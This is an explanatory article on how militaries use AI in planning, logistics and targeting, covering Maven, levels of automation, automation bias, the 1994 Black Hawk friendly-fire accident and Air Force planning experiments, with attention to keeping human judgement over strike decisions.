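# AI in military planning, logistics and targeting: how staff procedures are automated and how they fail in fast combat

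## How a headquarters plans, supplies and strikes, and where software comes in

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in planning, logistics and targeting mostly as staff software, which sorts intelligence reports, drafts plans and orders, forecasts what units will run out of, and proposes targets for an officer to approve. Nearly all of this happens in a headquarters, where a commander decides and a staff prepares the decisions and passes on the orders. Staffs followed written procedures long before they had computers, so the software takes over steps in an existing sequence. How well it works depends a good deal on what those steps were for.

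A standard operating procedure is a written routine for doing a recurring task the same way each time. The Department of the Army's *Army Tactical Standard Operating Procedures* (2011) reserves these routines for work that a unit can standardise without becoming less effective, and each one applies until someone orders otherwise. Armies depend on them because staff change posts often, and a newcomer who can read the routine needs less training, makes fewer errors and skips fewer steps. In *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, Scott (2024) writes that most planners in a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, are young, and that even the senior staff officers have often never taught anyone to plan. As a result, one person ends up planning the movement of troops while the rest of the plan lacks detail.

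The 2011 manual also warns against "unthinking dependence on outdated written procedures". The warning was about paper routines, which a sergeant can ignore after seeing that they no longer fit. A routine in code keeps running until somebody notices the problem and somebody else rewrites the code.

### The work in order

US Army staffs plan by following a routine called the military decision-making process. The staff receives a mission, analyses it, and develops several candidate plans, called courses of action. It tests each one against what the enemy might do and compares the results. The commander then chooses one, and the staff writes the order. The chapters of the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* follow these steps. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, warns staffs not to treat the process as a formality.

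A headquarters manages supply while it plans and carries out strikes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes four steps for supplying artillery ammunition. Planners first forecast demand from the expected pace of fighting and the planned targets. They then collect reports from every firing unit on what it holds and what it has fired, though these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Next they write the ammunition order, and then they arrange transport to the guns. Staff still do much of the coordination by voice, email and chat.

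Targeting has its own cycle, and the US joint manual *JP 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases, some of which can overlap. The commander sets objectives and priorities. Intelligence analysts study the enemy's systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, to work out which parts matter most, and open a folder of evidence on each candidate target. Regional commands start this work before any fighting and keep the results in a target database, the official list of places and objects that analysts have assessed as possible military targets. An entry can therefore be old by the time anyone strikes the target.

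A board then validates each candidate target, confirming that a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a force may shoot). Outside intelligence agencies may also examine a target, but *JP 3-60* makes this optional and reserves it for targets that analysts run a high risk of misjudging. The staff also keeps a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools. Specialists match weapons to targets and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a planned strike would cause to civilians and civilian property.

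The commander or a delegate approves a ranked list of targets, and the commander assigns forces to it. Some targets are sensitive enough to need approval from the defense secretary or the president. Units then plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess whether each one had the intended effect, which informs the next round of targeting. Much of the work happens before approval. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

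All of this describes deliberate targeting, which means planning strikes in advance against targets already known and listed. Dynamic targeting means striking targets that appear, or become urgent, too late for the planned cycle. The same target can be either, depending on timing. A fuel depot on tomorrow's list is a deliberate target. If it isn't on today's list and the commander decides it must be destroyed by this afternoon, it becomes a dynamic one. Some strikes combine the two, as when a staff plans an attack on a mobile missile launcher in advance and then waits for the launcher to appear.

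*JP 3-60* sets the same standards of rigour for deliberate and dynamic targets, though a dynamic target may get less detailed study before the strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that air forces hold back only a few aircraft for sudden tasks, so a commander who wants dozens of targets moved up has to put them through a 72-hour air planning cycle.

### What a decision support system does

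An AI decision support system is software that gathers data, produces assessments or recommendations and passes on orders, while a person formally decides. The US military's main one is Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no single clean definition in the literature and describe these systems by six functions, all of which a system has to perform:

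- Ingest: the system takes in data of many kinds and keeps them current, for example by combining drone imagery, weather reports and the positions of friendly units.
- Generate: it produces information for a particular user, such as a list for a logistics planner of the units most likely to run short of ammunition.
- Enable: users can build their own displays and workflows, so a watch officer can cut a crowded screen down to the one sector that matters tonight.
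- Automate: it carries out steps that follow from a decision. Once a person approves, Maven sends the target details and the fire order to an artillery unit.
- Share: it gives other authorised users the part of the data they may have, for instance a report without the passages that an ally may not see.
- Interface: it connects directly to older systems, as Maven does with the Army's artillery control software, so nobody has to retype coordinates.

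Much of this software just moves data between systems. Someone tracing a wrong coordinate has to check whether a model misread an image or a data feed was out of date, because the two faults need different repairs. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines decision support systems more loosely than CSET does, including tools that only flag information, only forecast or only recommend. A stand-alone program that spots tanks in photographs meets this definition but not CSET's.

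The label "AI" also covers very different systems. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should name the kind they mean.

Fixed rules are instructions that a programmer wrote by hand, so the same input always gives the same output, such as when a program calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An optimiser searches possible schedules or allocations for one that scores well on a goal its users set, within limits such as the number of trucks. Parcel companies plan deliveries this way. Image recognition software learns from labelled pictures which visual patterns go with "tank" or "truck", then looks for those patterns in new pictures. A scoring model gives each person or object a number for how closely their data resemble those of known cases. The US National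 Security Agency's Skynet program reportedly scored people in Pakistan this way, using phone records to look for the travel and calling habits of terrorist couriers.

A language model is an AI model that reads and writes text. It learns from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes new text piece by piece. Staffs use language models for summaries, plans and orders. An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by using other software. It chooses a tool, reads the result and uses it to choose the next step.

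These kinds of software fail differently. A language model can invent a bridge. An optimiser won't do that, but it will route every truck over a bridge that collapsed last week if nobody has updated the map. Real systems tend to combine several kinds, which makes it harder to tell afterwards which one failed.

### Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these weapons from decision support in two ways. An autonomous weapon works only at the point of attack, while decision support can shape almost every stage of the cycle. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, but the same mistake in decision support hurts nobody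 until a person believes and acts on it.

The distinction between decision support and a system that engages on its own is clear on paper but can blur in practice. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air defence missile system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and an operator decides whether to engage. In auto-fire mode, it engages without the operator. Suppose, as an illustration, that the operator in manual mode has eight seconds and can see only the system's own display. This is still formally decision support, since a person presses the button. But that person has no independent grounds for refusing, and over many engagements the results would probably look much like those of auto-fire. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a force's rules of engagement, its chain of command and the way it configures a system can determine which category the system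 falls into. They warn of the human becoming a "passive approver".

Commanders also want speed from these tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and in the next sentence that AI can cut processes that take hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true. Judging what a human decision amounted to in a given case requires knowing how long the approver had and what else they could look at.

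A person is "in the loop" when the system can't proceed until that person acts, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Nadibaidze and colleagues report a continuing worry that people in either role become rubber stamps, especially when a battle moves fast.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. An officer with this bias may approve a wrong target because the software suggested it, or overlook an ambulance because the software left it unmarked. The bias can also spread through a whole staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect officers to cross-check reports less if they assume the system has already done so.

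The errors often come from data mismatch, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions where it is used. A model trained to find tanks in European or winter images may do badly in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may do badly on blurred ones. Often the output shows no sign of a problem, since an image classifier can report a wrong answer with high confidence. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, there is generally no tool yet that warns operators when errors have become more likely. Mismatch is worse when combined with automation bias, because nothing prompts users who trust the software to check its answers.

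Mission command is the practice of giving subordinates the purpose of a task and leaving them to decide how to achieve it. It is official US Army policy, and the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* presents it as the Army's approach to command and control. Practice lags behind policy, which an article in the Army War College's online journal, War Room (2025), blames on a lack of trust and a bureaucratic aversion to risk. Standard procedures are meant to help, since a unit that already knows the routine parts of a job needs fewer orders. Software could support mission command by giving a junior commander a far better picture of the battle, but it could also undermine it by giving a distant headquarters the same picture, which may tempt it to interfere.

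### From Patriot to Maven

Militaries have used decision support systems since the 1970s, long before language models. Wood and colleagues describe the early ones as intricate decision trees, which are chains of hand-written if-then questions. In the 1980s the US military fielded two air defence systems, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, that contained rules of this general kind and could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators turned on that mode. Investigators have since learned a good deal from accidents with such systems about how crews and automation fail together.

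Project Maven is a fairly clear landmark in the move to software that learns from data. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 under Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, to find objects in drone video from the Middle East. Analysts had been watching all of this video themselves, and by 2019 it came to more than 4 million hours. Nadibaidze and colleagues recount that thousands of people labelled and sorted the data, and that the software was supporting operations against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria by the end of 2017. Google, an early contractor, did not renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018, but the project continued.

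Maven Smart System took longer to prove useful. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test "did not go especially well". Two years later the system was central to the corps' targeting, and by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top tier of American headquarters, had licences for it. Other forces were building their own systems, and journalists and researchers have described Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments at the tactical and strategic levels.

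During 2026 Maven spread well beyond targeting. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). More than 100,000 personnel were using it by late September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). These figures and announcements come from the organisation that bought the system, and they measure how widely it is used, not whether it has improved staff work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose portal for generative AI, has spread even further. It had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham,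 *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, September 2026), most of whom will never handle a target list.

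## Deciding which procedures to automate and how far

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would first automate work that requires a lot of data, coordination and people. Among such tasks, they favour the "pacing" process, the slowest one, which holds up the rest of an operation. Speeding up any other step saves labour but doesn't make the operation faster. Once the slowest step speeds up, a different step can become the slowest. After Maven sped up the Army's artillery targeting, the next worry was whether ammunition could keep pace.

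These criteria show where software might save time. Whether a force should use it also depends on how quickly people find out about its errors and whether they can undo them. If a program miscounts the fuel cans in a store, somebody will probably notice on the next visit and correct the figure. But if it wrongly marks a house as empty and the force bombs it, nobody can undo the strike, and a force that can't visit the site may never learn of the error. Developers also need to hear about errors before they can fix the software.

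Some questions do badly on these tests however good the software is. In an April 2025 report on AI for military decision-making, CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. A program can calculate where a shell will land, and an observer can soon check the result. There is no accurate model of what an enemy commander will do next and little data from past wars, and some uncertainty will remain whatever data a force collects. CSET also wants each tool to have a well-defined scope, since operators can misuse a flexible tool with no clear purpose. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, however, that AI developers have begun advertising systems that both analyse battlefield data and act on them.

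A force rarely has to automate a whole procedure. The US air planning cycle, for example, produces an air tasking order, the document that assigns a day's missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably choose the weapon for each target, so they would leave that choice to experienced planners and use software to gather the information they need. Allocating aircraft to hundreds of targets suits an optimiser, as planning parcel deliveries does. The full system doesn't exist yet, but they estimate that this step might take a few hours including review, down from 12 to 18. A computer can also easily fill in call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times, which is tedious work for people. They expect getting the data to be harder than writing the software, because much of it is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats.

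### Where AI was saving time by late 2026

In the best-known example, 20 people at the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. A lot besides AI changed in those nineteen years, and the comparison of staff numbers doesn't measure how often targets were wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the example as a success, but also warn that such savings may tempt leaders to cut people and time from steps that still need judgement.

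Most of the other evidence is testimony from officials. In *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, Mitchell (2026) reports on a November panel with two of them. Paul Damchik, a senior adviser on Army intelligence, said that automated target recognition had taken "a huge burden" off analysts. But he also said that vendors keep overpromising automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today". Software can search the material faster, but people still have to work out what it means. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, named personnel and logistics management as areas where AI helps. Mitchell gives no figures for hours saved or errors made.

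The split between these uses roughly matches the tests. Image recognition and personnel records involve large volumes and answers that people can often check, while an analyst's reading of an enemy's intentions may stay unconfirmed for months. Some newer uses fit less well. *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (Collins, 2026) lists both predictive maintenance and the screening and ranking of promotion candidates. Mechanics can inspect a part that software flags as likely to fail, but an officer whom it wrongly ranks low may never learn of the error.

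Office work accounts for much of the growth, though the reports cited here don't measure how much time AI saves. GenAI.mil had about half a million "power users" by September (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A Pentagon task force has been streamlining workflows for units including the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). The software company Salesforce announced that the Army's personnel command had approved its AI agents for work with sensitive information (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*).

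Officials have also used GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Lawmakers rely on such reports to oversee the Pentagon and may have no other source that would reveal an error. Saving time on a draft is worthwhile only if someone who knows the subject still reads it closely.

### Stages and levels of automation

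Once a force has picked a task to automate, it must decide how much of it to give to software. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. When a drone films a road, for example, software can steer the camera (the first stage), label a vehicle as a rocket launcher (the second), recommend which artillery battery should fire (the third) and send that battery its orders (the fourth).

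Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For choosing an action, the authors use a ten-point scale:

- Level 1: the person gets no help.
- Level 4: the software suggests one option.
- Level 5: the software carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: the person has a limited time to veto before the software acts.
- Level 7: the software acts, then informs the person.
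- Level 10: the software acts and ignores the person.

Calling a whole system "highly automated" therefore explains little, since Maven automates the sending of a fire order but not the decision to fire.

Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by its effect on the people who work with it, then by the software's reliability and how much harm a bad outcome would do. Automation changes people's jobs as well as replacing parts of them. An officer who used to plot positions by hand, for instance, now watches a screen and may lose track of the battle. Laboratory experiments generally find that more automation improves routine work but makes people cope worse when the automation fails. This problem seems most likely once software moves from analysing information to choosing actions.

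How well this carries over to a headquarters is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with critics that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want researchers to study artificial tasks less and real workplaces more. A force can still use the scale to write down who does what, but it has to try the arrangement with its own staff.

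### What a written routine leaves out

Even a well-chosen procedure can fail when programmers turn it into code, because it relies on assumptions that its author never wrote down. Suppose a brigade's routine has every company report its fuel by radio at 18:00, and the staff orders resupply from those reports. The author assumed that companies stop moving by evening, that radios work in the local terrain, that each company has a supply sergeant and that the reports arrive. One night a company in a deep valley sends nothing. A clerk who knows the sergeant tries another channel, or estimates the day's fuel use and subtracts it from yesterday's figure. Software might treat the missing report as "no fuel needed", or reuse yesterday's figure without marking it as old. The programmers didn't know to include the clerk's fix because the written routine never mentioned it.

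How far such an error spreads depends on what the sociologist Charles Perrow called coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the steps are interdependent and follow quickly with little slack, so a small fault can spread before anyone stops it. A loosely coupled system leaves room for delay and local repairs. *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026), by a US Air Force major, applies the idea to Air Force command. It proposes coupling information tightly, so that everyone sees the same picture, and decisions loosely, so that subordinate commanders can act on it. Automation often tightens both. If software drafts the fuel order directly from the reports and sends it, the wrong figure reaches the trucks without passing a clerk who might have questioned it.

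Local fixes can also cause trouble. Scott Snook, a retired Army colonel, coined the term practical drift for the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures" (quoted in the workplace safety magazine ISHN). People adapt a rule to local conditions, usually for good reasons. Paparone and Topic (2015) explain in *Practical drift and logistics policy* that these adaptations accumulate as units rotate, and the rule's original purpose fades. Snook developed the idea from an accident in which people, not AI, made the fatal decisions.

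### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and an AWACS radar aircraft was controlling both flights. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, which protected Iraq's Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, Leveson, Allen and Storey trace how the many procedures meant to prevent friendly fire failed together.

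One rule required fighters to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The Black Hawks flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that they had an official exception. Nobody told the F-15 pilots about the exception, so they expected to find no friendly helicopters. The two groups also couldn't talk to each other. The helicopters stayed on a different frequency, which the operation's commander understood to be a safety measure because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. To talk to them, the F-15 pilots would also have had to turn off their anti-jamming mode. Their orders told them to do so for several types of aircraft but left Black Hawks off the list.

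The AWACS crews had their own shortcut. One controller handled flights on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand each one to a second controller as it entered. Crews skipped this handoff for helicopters, which usually stayed near the border and weren't covered by any written procedure. The shortcut worked until that day, when the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. Mountains hid them from radar, and their symbol disappeared from the crew's screens. The surveillance officer put an arrow on a senior colleague's screen to ask about the symbol, but the colleague did not respond, and the system removed the arrow after 60 seconds.

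The lead F-15 pilot picked up a slow, low-flying radar contact and queried it electronically. One type of query got no reply, and another got the right reply for about a second and then nothing. The pilot flew past to look and mistook the two Black Hawks for Hinds, a Russian helicopter that Iraq used. The pilots had trained with photographs of helicopters taken from the ground, and none showed a Black Hawk with the extra fuel tanks that these two carried. When asked to confirm the identification, the wingman radioed "tally two", meaning only that two helicopters were in sight. The lead pilot took this as confirmation, and both pilots fired.

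Drift doesn't explain everything here, because the pilots also broke a rule that required them to report unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them. A senior officer had repeated that rule about a week earlier, after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, officials blamed poor discipline among the F-15 pilots and saw no reason for haste. The rules were meant to slow such encounters down. GAO also rejected the accident board head's conclusion that the F-15s got no reply because the helicopters were using the wrong identification code. A later Air Force analysis indicated that some of the queries should have worked regardless of the code, but it never established why they didn't.

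The operation's commander also flew with an F-16 squadron and saw the helicopters' schedule in its briefings, so the commander assumed that every squadron received it. The F-16 squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the schedule, but the F-15 squadron's leader had not.

Before anyone writes code, a force has to compare the written procedure with what people actually do and find out why they differ. Software that followed the written orders of 1994 would have treated any helicopter in the zone before the sweep as unknown, while software that copied the crews' habits would have skipped the handover. Programmers as well as logisticians could use the system that Paparone and Topic suggest, which would link each logistics rule electronically to a record of why it exists, the staff comments that shaped it and a forum where users can question it.

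As part of the remedy, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily air tasking order within 24 hours of the shootdown. Sending one current schedule to every squadron is a good candidate for automation because software does this well, and automating it doesn't change who decides whether to fire.

### The tests applied to four procedures

The entries below are judgements, and conditions such as radio jamming can change them.

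| Procedure | Data, coordination and labour | When an error shows | Can people undo it? | Reasonable split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status report | Many small entries from many units | At the next physical count | Yes, until someone acts on it | Software collects the figures and marks old or missing ones; the unit confirms |
| Ammunition order | Heavy on all three | Hours or days later, when guns run short or trucks bring the wrong shells | Partly, by rerouting trucks | Software drafts the order; a logistics officer approves it |
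| Target nomination | Very heavy, from many kinds of intelligence | Sometimes only after a strike | Yes, if a later check catches it | Software gathers and sorts the evidence; an analyst makes the case |
| Strike approval | Light, if the evidence is ready | After the strike, or never | No | Software shows the evidence and its age; the commander decides |

The procedures in these rows depend on one another. Automating status reports is less safe than it looks when ammunition orders draw on them automatically, because a clerical error can then leave a battery without shells. Staff can reverse a target nomination only if someone later in the process examines it independently. If automation bias weakens that check, a wrong nomination is about as hard to undo as a wrong strike.

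Software can considerably shorten the work of assembling the evidence, which can take hours. Automating the commander's approval would save little time, because that judgement may take only minutes, and it might remove the last chance to notice a mistake.

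## Drafting plans and orders

A commander might order a brigade to cross a river, destroy the force on the other side and seize an objective behind it. For each of several courses of action, the staff has to work out which units cross at which bridge, in what order and with what support. Language models can now write these courses of action in seconds, but people still need time to check whether they would work, and few published experiments measure how long the checking takes.

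### From guidance to orders

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a planning program that they built at the US Army Research Laboratory on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model now long out of date. They published the program's full instructions, so the steps are easy to follow:

1. The user enters the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of friendly and enemy units with their positions. The program adds short extracts from Army doctrine on forms of attack and defence.
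2. The model writes one or more courses of action. Each has a name, a summary and one command for every friendly unit.
3. The program draws the plans on a map. The user picks one and types changes, such as telling both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft, and the model revises the plan.
4. Once the user approves a plan, the program turns its commands into code that simulated units obey, which takes the place of a written order. It then runs the battle several times and reports the score and the losses on each side.

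The Army usually tests and compares courses of action before choosing one, but COA-GPT's user chose from a map and a short summary and saw the simulated results only afterwards.

The instructions also required the model to explain why each plan was feasible (possible with the time, space and resources available), acceptable (worth its cost and risk), suitable (able to accomplish the mission) and distinguishable (significantly different from the others). Army planners apply the same four tests. But the model wrote both the plan and the explanation, so the word "feasible" in a summary didn't mean that anyone had calculated fuel or travel times.

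Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units attacking 17 enemy units across four bridges. Each version of the program fought 50 simulated battles. The best version, which had received two rounds of human comments, scored 3.4 percent below a human expert. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the older AI methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because each unit kept to its first command for the whole battle, while the expert and the other programs could issue new ones. The score counted bridge crossings and losses but not fuel or ammunition. The experiment showed that a language model could write a coherent plan for a simple battle, but the enemy ground units waited in fixed positions, so it couldn't show how the plan would fare against an enemy who reacts.

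The Pentagon wants newer systems to help with the comparison too. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that in March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for a planning system called Thunderforge. Scale AI provides the AI agents, Anduril provides software that combines sensor data, and Microsoft provides a language model. The agents are supposed to simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action, according to MeriTalk. The first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) reports that they will use it to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and carry out strategic assessments.

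These descriptions come from the contract announcement, so they cover what the Pentagon ordered but not how well it works. The planned uses are also far harder to check than a river crossing, because a mistaken assumption in a campaign plan may take months to discover.

Comparing plans requires predicting what the enemy will do, and the US Air Force intends to use AI for that as well. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, as saying that the tools for exploring its own plans "apply equally well" to the enemy's. Niewood also said that the fog of war, meaning the confusion and missing information of real combat, "is not something we really know how to incorporate". If the same model drafts the plan and plays the enemy, it is likely to overlook the same things in both roles. Having a human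 officer play the enemy reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the officer has different blind spots.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The joint air tasking cycle shows how much work lies between choosing a plan and issuing an order. It produces one day's missions for all the aircraft in an operation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco go through the cycle stage by stage and suggest where software could help:

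| Stage | Hours before missions start | Product | Possible use of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | The air commander's directive | Outside their study |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | A ranked target list | One shared record replaces spreadsheets and slides |
| Weapon choice and allocation | 48 to 18 | A master attack plan | Software gathers data for choosing weapons; an optimiser allocates aircraft |
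| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order, an airspace order and special instructions | Software fills in details and drafts the documents |
| Execution | 0, then for 24 hours | The missions | Existing tools already help |
| Assessment | During and after the missions | Reports on what the strikes achieved | Language models could process reports faster |

Even when everything goes well, three or four days pass between a commander's guidance and the first strikes. The US military first set this timeline during the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, one of whom saw it firsthand, write that the delay often frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

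The cycle takes so long because the choices depend on one another. The right weapon depends on the target and on whether the commander wants a building disabled for a week or destroyed. The right aircraft depends on the weapon and on the air defences along the route, and each aircraft needs tankers, escorts and radio frequencies. If planners add a target after the list closes, 36 hours before the missions, they have to take aircraft from another mission, which forces changes to the rest of the plan. People can rarely work through all of this in time, but an optimiser might, which would make late changes possible.

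Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that software could speed up steps that now take 60 of the cycle's 72 hours. The 60 hours is the sum of the three middle stages, which overlap and together take 48 hours from start to finish. Another 12 hours pass between the finished order and the first missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect an optimiser to save time on allocation, which might shorten the cycle by about half a day if nothing else delayed it.

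A shared record could also prevent some lethal mistakes. Staffs now keep separate copies of the target list, partly because classification rules and poor communications stop them from working on the same file. If analysts move a building from the target list to the no-strike list, somebody with an old copy may still plan to bomb it. With a single record, everyone would see the correction at once. The drawback is that a wrong entry would also reach everyone, and no one would have a different copy that might reveal the error.

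Writing the orders is mostly a job for ordinary software. The air tasking order and the airspace order have rigid formats because other computers read them. The special instructions are prose for aircrews, and language models have been proposed for drafting them and for preparing versions that omit what a partner nation may not see. These roles are kept narrow to limit the risk of invented facts. A model could still reverse an airspace rule by dropping the word "not", so someone has to compare the prose with the plan.

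### The Air Force's DASH and MASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more test results for planning software than Thunderforge's sponsors have. It divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, the work of directing forces during an operation, according to DefenseScoop. In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), developers have about two weeks to build tools for these decisions and test them with the officers and airmen who make those decisions. A larger version called MASH links several decisions.

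In the first DASH, battle managers from the US and Canada worked through a simulated battle without help and then through similar ones with the new tools. Four companies and a military team wrote the software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Six companies and a military team took part in each of the next three events. British operators joined for DASH 3 (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*), and members of the US Space Force joined for MASH, which four allied nations observed (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Henley works in public affairs for an Air Force command and control wing, so these are the service's own accounts of its experiments.

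| Event | Task | Speed and number of options | Workable answers and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permitted against an object | Teams with software decided seven times faster; software answered more than twice as many problems as people alone | Three times as many valid answers; errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Software took under 10 seconds and gave 30 times as many options | Errors on par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
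| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write full courses of action | Software took under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% valid; people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One officer's team did five or six tasks in the time of one | No figures in the published accounts |
| DASH, July 2026 | Ambiguous problems with changing rules of engagement | No figures in Henley's account | No figures in Henley's account |

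Some of the speed figures measure the software's output alone, while others measure how quickly people finish the job with its help. For DASH 2, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told a reporter that the software was 16 times faster (DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). Major General Robert Claude said that it wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while people wrote three in about 16 minutes. From this, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold advantage per plan. In the accounts of people working with the software, as in DASH 1 and MASH, the gain is five- to sevenfold, which is still large and is a better guide to what a headquarters might get.

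Some of the fast plans in DASH 2 wouldn't have worked. Claude said that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. An experienced officer would catch that error, but somebody in a hurry might not, because the rest of the plan could be right. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's account with the Air Force's enthusiastic press release. A participant also told DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of the event, that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

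The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy on par with people's. But at the same error rate, thirty times as many options include thirty times as many bad ones, which can leave staff with much more to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If, for illustration, 70 percent of those were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. Nobody will read 300 plans during a battle, so people will look at the few that the software ranks highest. The error rate among those few matters most, and the published accounts don't give it.

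The most striking comparison, from DASH 3, set the best of several tools against the typical human result. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports further caveats from Ohlund. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their training and put them under time pressure, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background just beforehand, which people partly forgot but the best software retained. The company behind the 97 percent tool had also reworked the spreadsheets and text in advance so that its software could read them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

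The result doesn't show that developers had fixed errors caused by weather, like the one Claude described after DASH 2, because the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers announced its effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed.

The tools may help most when they suggest something the user would never have considered. A staff sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that a satellite might sometimes be a safer way to investigate an object than the reconnaissance aircraft that came to mind first. The sergeant also admitted lacking the training to make full use of other services' equipment. People without that training have the most to gain from such suggestions, but they are also the least able to tell when one is wrong.

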